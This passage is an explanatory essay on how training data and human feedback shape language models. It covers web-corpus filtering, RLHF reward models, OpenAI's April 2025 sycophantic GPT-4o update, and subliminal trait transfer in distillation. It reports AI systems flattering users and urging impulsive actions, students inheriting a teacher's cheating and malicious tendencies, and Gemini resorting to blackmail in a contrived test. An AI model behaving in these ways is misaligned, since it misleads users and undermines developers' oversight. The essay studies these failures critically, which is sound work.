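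This is a sensible way to choose rules whose effects nobody can predict, but the scores came from only eight tests. If a kind of text doesn't affect those scores, the pipeline could keep or remove it without anyone noticing. FineWeb's makers warn that it probably contains little computer code. Before releasing it, they masked email addresses and public IP addresses, but they describe no step for names or phone numbers.

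### A small classifier trained on a large model's scores

For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational text, the team used a language model to judge whether pages were worth learning from, which rules about punctuation can't do. Llama 3, a large model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. The team's written instructions told it to award one point for some basic information on an educational topic, and further points if the page was, for example, coherent or suitable for a school curriculum. They told it to focus on primary and middle school pupils so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts.

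Running Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to predict Llama's scores. The classifier turns each page into a vector and applies a linear formula fitted to 410,000 of those scores. On the other 50,000 pages, it had an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages that Llama had scored 3 or higher. F1 combines the share of the classifier's selections that Llama had scored this high with the share of these high-scoring pages that the classifier found. The 82% therefore measures agreement with Llama, and Penedo and colleagues report no comparison with scores from people.

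The team kept every page that the classifier scored 3 or higher, a threshold they chose by training models on the filtered text. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 33% for a model trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

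Filtering made the model better at some kinds of text and worse at others. The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 32 to 23 on scientific papers, but rose from 247 to 575 on a collection of tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on a matching collection of tweets by white Americans. The filter was not intended to make the model worse at reading tweets, but a filter that looks for school lessons will remove most text that resembles tweets.

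People could have scored the 460,000 pages. At one minute a page, the work would have taken one person just under four years, or a team of 50 about a month. A small classifier could have learned from their scores in the same way.

### Whose text a word list removed

Dodge and colleagues audited C4 after other researchers had trained well-known models on it. They examined where its text came from, what it contained and what the filters had removed.

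One of C4's filters deletes every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. The list's original purpose was to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene searches. The filter removed 30 million documents, which made up about 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters but contained 21% of the tokens. The deleted documents were therefore more than three times as long, on average, as those that survived, probably because a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word.

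Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted documents and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" and another of 50 that mentioned "gay", and judged 22% of the first and 36% of the second inoffensive. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

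They then used a model that estimates which dialect of English a document is in:

| Dialect | Share removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets and census data, so its classifications of web pages are uncertain, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The word list explains only part of the shortage of African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the figures above imply that it would have made up about 0.11% without the word list. The rest of the shortage must come from the other filters, what is on the web, or the dialect model's errors.

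Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists like this one. FineWeb's developers left the list out when they adopted other C4 rules, and relied instead on blocking adult sites by URL. They report in its documentation that a significant number of harmful or toxic documents remain.

The audit also found text that nobody had planned to include. Google's patent search contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of them had probably been machine-translated. C4 also contained test questions and, for three kinds of writing task, between 2% and 25% of the reference answers word for word. A model trained on C4 could therefore do well on those tests by repeating text from its training data.

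Finally, the researchers looked for a link between the text and a model's behaviour. In 294,000 questions, they asked a model pretrained on C4 to choose between people of two ethnicities, and it tended to favour "Jewish" over "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" are positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The two results are consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that the text caused the model's preference, which would require training the model again on different text.

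### Searching a whole corpus

An auditor can also have a computer go through every document. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents tools that do this by counting and searching. Counting can reveal duplicates, the most common phrases, the websites that supply the most text, and strings that look like personal details. Searching can show whether a test question appears in the corpus.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for text that the Swiss project SwissAI had selected to train a language model. The text was a filtered version of FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. They indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts, which total about 1.5 terabytes. The index lists every place where each word occurs, like the index of a book. The user supplies a list of words or phrases, and the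 program returns the number of matches and a snippet of the text around each one. Most searches took milliseconds, and none took more than two seconds.

Building the index is slower but practical. Indexing the German part took nearly eight hours. A 363-gigabyte snapshot of the original FineWeb took under nine hours, so 96 snapshots of that size would take about five weeks with the same setup.

Altemir Marinas and colleagues argue that earlier studies of harmful web text could have missed rare material because they examined only samples. This is a good argument for indexing the whole corpus. Researchers reported in 2025 that a small, nearly constant number of harmful documents can affect models of different sizes, so rare material can matter even in a very large corpus. But neither searching an index nor random sampling reliably finds harmful text that someone has planted and wants to hide,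 because that person could avoid the words an auditor is likely to search for, and a random sample is very unlikely to include any of a few hundred documents among billions.

### Whether people can recognise useful text

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence against having people judge training text. Their project fixes the model and the training procedure, so any difference in scores comes from the data. They started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and compared several filters by training a model on what each kept.

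They also asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to rate 499 random documents as good or bad for training a language model. Three people rated each document, and the majority decided. The instructions gave a recipe for noodles with mushrooms as an example of a good document and a page of telephone numbers for a prayer group as a bad one.

The researchers then used AUC to measure how well each filter separated the documents people had called good from the rest. The filter with the highest AUC, about 0.82, uses a language model to judge whether a document would be helpful. A model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on a combination of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Several filters based on fastText, a simple text classifier, produced models that scored above 31. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models had about the same AUC, roughly 0.73.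 Agreement with people therefore did not predict which filter would produce the better model.

One possible explanation is that the raters were unreliable. All three agreed on 281 of the 499 documents, and any two agreed 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. But the researchers repeated part of the analysis with only the 281 unanimous documents and still found no consistent relationship, so disagreement among the raters can't be the whole explanation.

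The researchers suggest instead that people might choose text with too little variety. This is plausible, since a rater sees one document at a time and can't tell whether the corpus already has many similar ones. But nobody tested this by training a model on text chosen by people, or by a classifier trained on their ratings. The experiment also used only small models, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers say they could not sufficiently study how much scores vary between training runs.

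The ratings also mixed two questions, because the instructions told people to consider both how useful a document was for the tests and whether it contained personal information or vulgar language. If a rater rejected a helpful page because it listed someone's home address, a filter that kept the page would agree less with people but might still produce a higher score. The result is therefore a good reason not to pay people to pick useful pages one by one, but it doesn't show that people are bad at noticing private data or at working out why a filter has gone wrong, which FineWeb's makers did by looking at their 2013 snapshot.

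Human judgement also had a large effect on the best filter at an earlier stage, when people chose the examples of good and ordinary text from which the fastText classifier learned. The resulting language model scored 35.7 when the good text came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was a mixture of instructions and answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. These models were larger than the ones in the comparison with human ratings. Reddit users had selected the posts by voting, though not with language models in mind.

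FastText scores a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, similar to how the simplest spam filters work. Someone could list the words and pairs that raise the score most and look for odd ones, as with "george". This would take a few hours, which is very little work for a filter that discards 90% of documents.

### Hand-picked sources and sorted pools

Some corpora rely more on sources that people picked. The Pile, an English corpus of about 340 billion tokens from 2020, combines separate collections with pages from one Common Crawl snapshot. Its makers filtered those pages with a classifier that favours text similar to pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

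Li and colleagues tested whether hand-picked sources still help. They replaced a third of the web text in several corpora with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised the score from 23.7 to 25.9 with C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 with their own strictly filtered corpus. So a good filter can do better than a well-chosen list of sources, at least on these tests, which did not measure coding or mathematics well. But with a short list of sources, a person can find out what each one contains and who wrote it. FineWeb records the address of every page, but there are billions of addresses, too many for people to look up.

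*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more recent pipeline that sorts 8 trillion tokens of web text. One classifier assigns each document to one of 24 topics, such as politics or adult content, and another scores its quality. The pipeline then divides each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality, which makes 480 groups, and the developers choose how much text to use from each.

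Because each topic has its own tiers, the developers can drop the worst politics pages without reducing the share of politics. FineWeb-Edu's single threshold, by contrast, sharply reduced the share of text about entertainment, business and travel. Grouping pages this way could also make reading them more useful. Someone worried about medical advice could read 300 documents from the top tier of a health topic instead of 300 from the whole pool, where few would be about health. They would still miss any health pages that the classifiers had put under the wrong topic.

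## Human ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

After pretraining, a language model is good at continuing text, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because either can follow a question on web pages. Developers turn the model into an assistant in post-training, partly by asking people which of its answers they like.

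The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers without anyone having to read them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### How a comparison becomes a reward

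The reward model gives each answer a single number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between their rewards into a probability. The difference between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a person will prefer the first answer. The pneumonia model also added up its terms in log odds.

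Suppose a user asks whether to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. Answer A explains the risks, and answer B calls it a brilliant idea. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will choose A. If she chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If she chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The gradient then pushes B's score up and A's down, and it is more than twice as large as when she chooses A.

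The rater doesn't have to give a reason. If raters often choose answers like B, the reward model will learn that praise earns a high score, because the formula doesn't distinguish a better answer from one the rater merely enjoyed reading.

### Forty contractors

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used this method to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Their work went into the first two of three stages:

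| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors did |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | Wrote answers for the model to imitate |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | Ranked four to nine answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | Nothing, because the reward model scored the answers |

Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million. If each ranking took ten minutes, which is a guess, 40 people working full time could have finished in three and a half weeks.

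This small amount of work had a large effect. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted their choices 72% of the time, about as well as a second contractor would have. Its accuracy was 70% for contractors whose rankings it had not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers.

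The contractors also judged answers to other people's questions. For a time they marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI stopped asking for this because it required too much speculation about what the user would do with the answer. A rater can see that an answer is rude or wrong, but cannot see whether the user later lost his savings by acting on it.

Since the reward model is only an imperfect copy of the raters, a language model trained hard against it can end up with answers that it overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

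total reward = r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

The fraction is the answer's probability under the current model (π_RL) divided by its probability under the model from the first stage (π_SFT), and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely gets a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from the first-stage model, but it can't correct a preference that the raters really have.

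*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which reports an earlier OpenAI experiment, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Good results show that the model has learned to satisfy those raters, but not that their ratings measure what the developers care about. Ouyang and colleagues also had a separate group of contractors judge InstructGPT, and this group preferred it about as often as the first group did. That was a useful check, though both groups came from the same suppliers and could easily have had the same tastes.

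### The update that flattered users

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which a model may gain by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it.

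By then OpenAI was combining many reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules (the Model Spec), and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

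An invented example shows how this can happen. Two answers each get a score from the main signal and a score from the thumbs signal, and the developer combines them with fixed weights:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Combined 80:20 | Combined 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

With weights of 80:20, training favours the frank answer, and with 70:30 it favours the flattering one, even though the answers and ratings are the same. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from that signal.

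OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the episode, gives a simpler account, in which OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the later explanation, because people rate an answer right after reading it, when they can tell whether it pleased them but often not whether it was good advice.

### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

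| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with experienced staff | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test that counts the same kind of ratings. Similarly, the pneumonia and X-ray models had done well on tests because the test cases came from the same hospitals as the training cases.

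The staff who talked to the model came closer to finding the problem. They know the Model Spec well, and OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks". They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but OpenAI had not made sycophancy part of the release checks.

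OpenAI then released the update because its test results were good, despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this "the wrong call". That is obvious in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out well. If testers feel uneasy about every update, a vague complaint is a poor reason to stop a release, though it would still have been a good reason to test for another day. Someone could have written a hundred prompts describing bad plans and counted how often the old and new versions approved of them, which might have measured what the testers had noticed.

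OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The aggregated ratings probably helped cause the flattery and then made the flattering model look successful. The few people who read its answers closely noticed a change, but they didn't identify it as flattery before the release. They could judge the model's manner across a whole conversation, which can't be done from one person's thumbs-up on one answer.

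OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to testers' conversations and long-term user satisfaction, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. The change to the blocking rule matters most, because it addresses the mistaken decision to release the update. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do, so a trial will help only if OpenAI asks them for more than a rating.

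### AI feedback under written principles

Developers can also replace some of the raters with a model. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, people write principles for good answers, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used model judgements for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. A reward model learned from both, and the rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

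A constitution's principles are in ordinary language, so people can read and argue about them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this as one of the main differences from RLHF, where the values are only implicit in a large number of human choices. Someone who wanted to know whether the InstructGPT contractors had rewarded flattery would have had to analyse their rankings, but she can check a constitution for a principle about it.

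But she would also need to check how the model applies it. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy in April 2025, but it still trained a sycophantic model because the combined rewards favoured behaviour that broke the rule. A written principle affects training only through the judgements a model makes with it. There can be hundreds of thousands of these judgements, but people can inspect a random sample, as they can with documents in a web corpus.

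### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

People still rate model answers, even with AI feedback in use. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The investigation, published by 404 Media, is based on leaked documents and an interview with someone who works on the prompts. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the investigation.

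This requires much closer reading than a thumbs-up does. The summary also makes the contractor think about what the user wanted before judging the answers. The guides tell contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as human. OpenAI has a strong reason to reduce sycophancy, since several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to people's suicides.

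The contractors know to look for flattery because OpenAI has already had a problem with it. Answers with a new fault that isn't in the guide could still get good ratings. One contractor said the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted each other. Two ratings of the same answer may therefore differ because the contractors were following different instructions.

Close reading also exposes users' private information. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details from the conversations, but acknowledges that it misses some. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. The setting that allows this use of conversations is on by default for consumer accounts, while Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews only the chats of users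 who have opted in. Contractors for Meta said they also saw private details, including real names (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Fortune).

Raters may also have too little time. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's account of a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini. Her employer cut the time for each task from 30 minutes to 15, and each response had about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading two such responses once, at the average speed of 238 words a minute, takes just over four minutes. That leaves less than 11 minutes to check every factual claim and write up a judgement.

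### Raters who use AI

A week after the Project Lily report, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One internal document shows that such projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

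Other contractors must check the work by eye. Their instructions forbid them to use AI, even for grammar or translation, or to use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, typical punctuation and suspiciously fast work. The evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, and Cox does not say how many people use AI or how many get caught.

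Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured the problem among people who answer online surveys. In July and August 2025 they paid participants $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. Their software recorded copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who both copied a question and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted text at least once for every open question, and anyone who admitted using AI.

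Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a site used mainly by academic researchers, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where the ImageNet team had found its workers. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, and they had no way to confirm who had used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or may have been the same person. The gap between the sites is still far too large to be due to chance. An earlier study by Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to summarise text.

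These rates can't be applied to OpenAI's contractors. One of them said the work pays more than $50 an hour, and a person with that much to lose may be more careful. But the survey casts doubt on how reviewers catch AI use. Two people who read the answers judged 11 of the flagged participants to be legitimate. The flagged participants also weren't faster. Their median time was about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though this difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't solve the problem either, because 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

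Researchers who depend on crowd workers have begun to survey each other about workers' use of AI. The questionnaire in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) includes questions about what signs made respondents suspect AI use and whether respondents used AI to fill in the questionnaire.

How much bad ratings harm a reward model depends on whether the errors tend to favor the same kind of answer. Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the better of two answers. If one rater in ten always chooses the answer he likes less, the share of ratings favoring the better answer falls from 80% to 74%. The reward model would still learn to score that answer higher, but by a smaller margin.

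AI use is probably more harmful than this kind of sabotage. Xu and Malkin found that the flagged answers were longer than the others and more alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35. Raters who ask the same chatbot which answer is better will tend to make the same mistakes, and hiring more of them won't average those mistakes out.

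## Traits that pass through filtered training data

Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers that an existing model, the teacher, has written. This is called distillation, and it is a cheap way to give a small model much of a larger one's ability. The datasets can be small enough to read, since one person spending five seconds on each answer could look through 10,000 short answers in two working days. Several experiments suggest that the student can still pick up a bad habit from the teacher after reviewers remove the answers that show it, even when no visible trace of the habit is left.

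### A liking for owls

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, they made a teacher model favour owls and had it continue sequences of whole numbers. A student model trained on those sequences named the owl as its favourite animal. In another experiment, the teacher tended to give malicious answers. Students trained on its numbers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

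In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment with open models, mainly one from Alibaba's Qwen family. They told the model in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything but three-digit numbers and separators. They trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the animal prompt. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. With the model's default system prompt, the best students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

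Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the original filter had missed some references to the traits. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones associated with a trait. Better evidence against her explanation is that the preference passed only between models built on the same base, and not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers alluded to owls in some way that people had overlooked, a different model should be able to learn from the allusion too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also recounts that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, even though a person would see no meaningful difference between the shuffled and unshuffled lists.

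### Why the starting point matters

The original study includes a theorem about one small training step. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and training the teacher then moves its weights by Δ. In the version that Zhang and Chen (2026) give in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, the student's first step towards imitating the teacher is proportional to

JᵀJΔ

J is a table of slopes that records how much each output the student imitates would change if each weight rose slightly. If Δ is the change in the teacher's weights, JΔ is approximately the change that the teacher's training made to those outputs. Jᵀ converts the output change that the student is trained to reproduce into changes in the student's weights. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative because it is a square, so the student never starts by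 moving away from the teacher.

A made-up network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both weights start at zero. The network outputs a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Owl training raises the teacher's b to 1, so the teacher now outputs 1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and is trained to output 1. The data don't indicate which of the teacher's weights changed, so a gradient step raises both of the student's, say to 0.1. The student's preference for owls is now 0.1, though its training data contained only numbers. In a different student network, where a higher b lowered the output, the same training would have pushed b down.

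The theorem applies only to the first training step, and it guarantees nothing if the trait did not affect the outputs that the student imitates. Over many steps the slopes change, and the student can learn to match the teacher's outputs without acquiring the trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, therefore tested a full training run on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the three extra outputs on images of random noise. Without training on any digit images or labels, the student recognised an average of 55% of test digits over 100 runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

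At each step, Kitkana and Arora also compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, the student matched the three outputs as well as before but recognised only 10% of digits. So a small but steady overlap caused the transfer, at least in this network. Removing it isn't a practical defence against unknown traits, because calculating the overlap requires a test for the trait.

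### How far the effect reaches in language models

The effect is less dependable in language models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The effect varied greatly with the correction's size, called its rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left the prompt out.

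*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found that traits transferred only with low-rank training. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector. When they cancelled the student's vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. When they instead cancelled the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the training numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. This would also explain why traits fail to pass between different models, because the same vector means different things inside each.

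Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* gave an earlier explanation based on pairs of tokens whose probabilities rise together. Telling a model to love the number 087 made it more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Such linked tokens may partly explain how traits pass through the data, but Blank and colleagues cite a later experiment in which traits still passed without them. In that experiment, the signal lay in the relatively few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Finding those positions requires comparing several teachers.

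Nief and colleagues go too far in calling subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. Kitkana and Arora's digit network showed the effect without LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud's team found it most reliably. But the results from Nief's team are a good reason not to assume that every student model inherits its teacher's traits.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated traits. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original study.

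| Trait | What the student learned from | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Text of 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Token probabilities for 90,000 number sequences | 0% (prompts with male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Token probabilities for 100,000 number sequences | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

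The letter-counting experiment has good controls. In its first version, the student trained on the teacher's answers reached 44.1%, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts stayed at 26.6%. A model from a different family learned nothing from the teacher's answers, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

But only the letter-counting student in the table learned from text alone. The other two were also trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to up to 32 possible tokens at each position, which a person reading the number sequences would not see. Developers do distil models this way, so the risk is real, but these two results are weaker evidence about whether reading the text would be enough. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the French experiment with text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the student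 answered in French at most 17% of the time.

A developer who tests the student only for the teacher's trait may also miss a different trait that the student picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student sometimes picks up a related colour more strongly than the teacher's favourite.

### Gemini's trouble with dates

Lists of numbers are an artificial case, but researchers at Google DeepMind found a more ordinary form of the problem in the company's own model, Gemini, and described it in two informal posts in 2026. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through other stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored very similarly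 on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. Most of the safety-relevant traits in these tests therefore seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers limit the claim to Gemini and say it may not hold for later versions.

People can inspect fine-tuning data by reading it. One person could read 10,000 prompts and answers averaging 300 words in about five weeks. But in the second post, the Google DeepMind team reports that removing answers with undesirable properties often works poorly. The team examined two traits in detail. Gemini tends to doubt the dates of documents from 2026 when asked to summarise them, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test that gives it the opportunity.

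To find the source of these traits, the team swapped answers between Gemini and Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, which shows neither trait after its own fine-tuning. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them in two separate runs. The traits did not appear when the answers came from Olmo's data, so pretraining alone had not determined them. They appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. Only the answers differed between the runs, so they must have caused the different results.

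Next they mixed the two sets. When they chose at random which prompts got Gemini's answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail needed a smaller share. The team then guessed which prompts mattered most and changed only those. For date confusion these were the prompts that mention dates, and for blackmail the ones that involve role-play. Each group made up about 5 to 10% of the data. The results for date confusion were as follows, and blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-play prompts:

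| Answers to prompts that mention dates | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |

A careful reader of the training data could have found the right prompts, deleted them, and still not fixed the problem. The student still has to respond when a user asks about a date, and it apparently generalises from Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers give it something else to imitate. The team isn't sure whether the student picks up a whole Gemini-like character or just generalises from milder examples of the same behaviour. For blackmail, they suspect that Gemini's answers teach a readiness to play roles. They also found that changing the answers to a group of refusal prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail, so the cause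 is not all in one part of the data.

The team gives two reasons for thinking that this isn't subliminal learning. The traits passed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash, which had different starting weights. The student also showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, which doesn't look like simple copying. The first reason is weaker than it seems, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects, as Olmo's do. The mixing results are more persuasive. Date confusion rose gradually when Gemini's answers were mixed in at random, but Gemini's answers to the date prompts alone were enough to produce it, so the subject of the answers clearly mattered.

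This evidence all comes from blog posts about one model family, and the results are mostly charts that the team describes as preliminary. Still, they suggest a remedy that another developer could test, which is replacing answers that teach a bad habit with good ones instead of deleting them.

### Estimating the influence of one example

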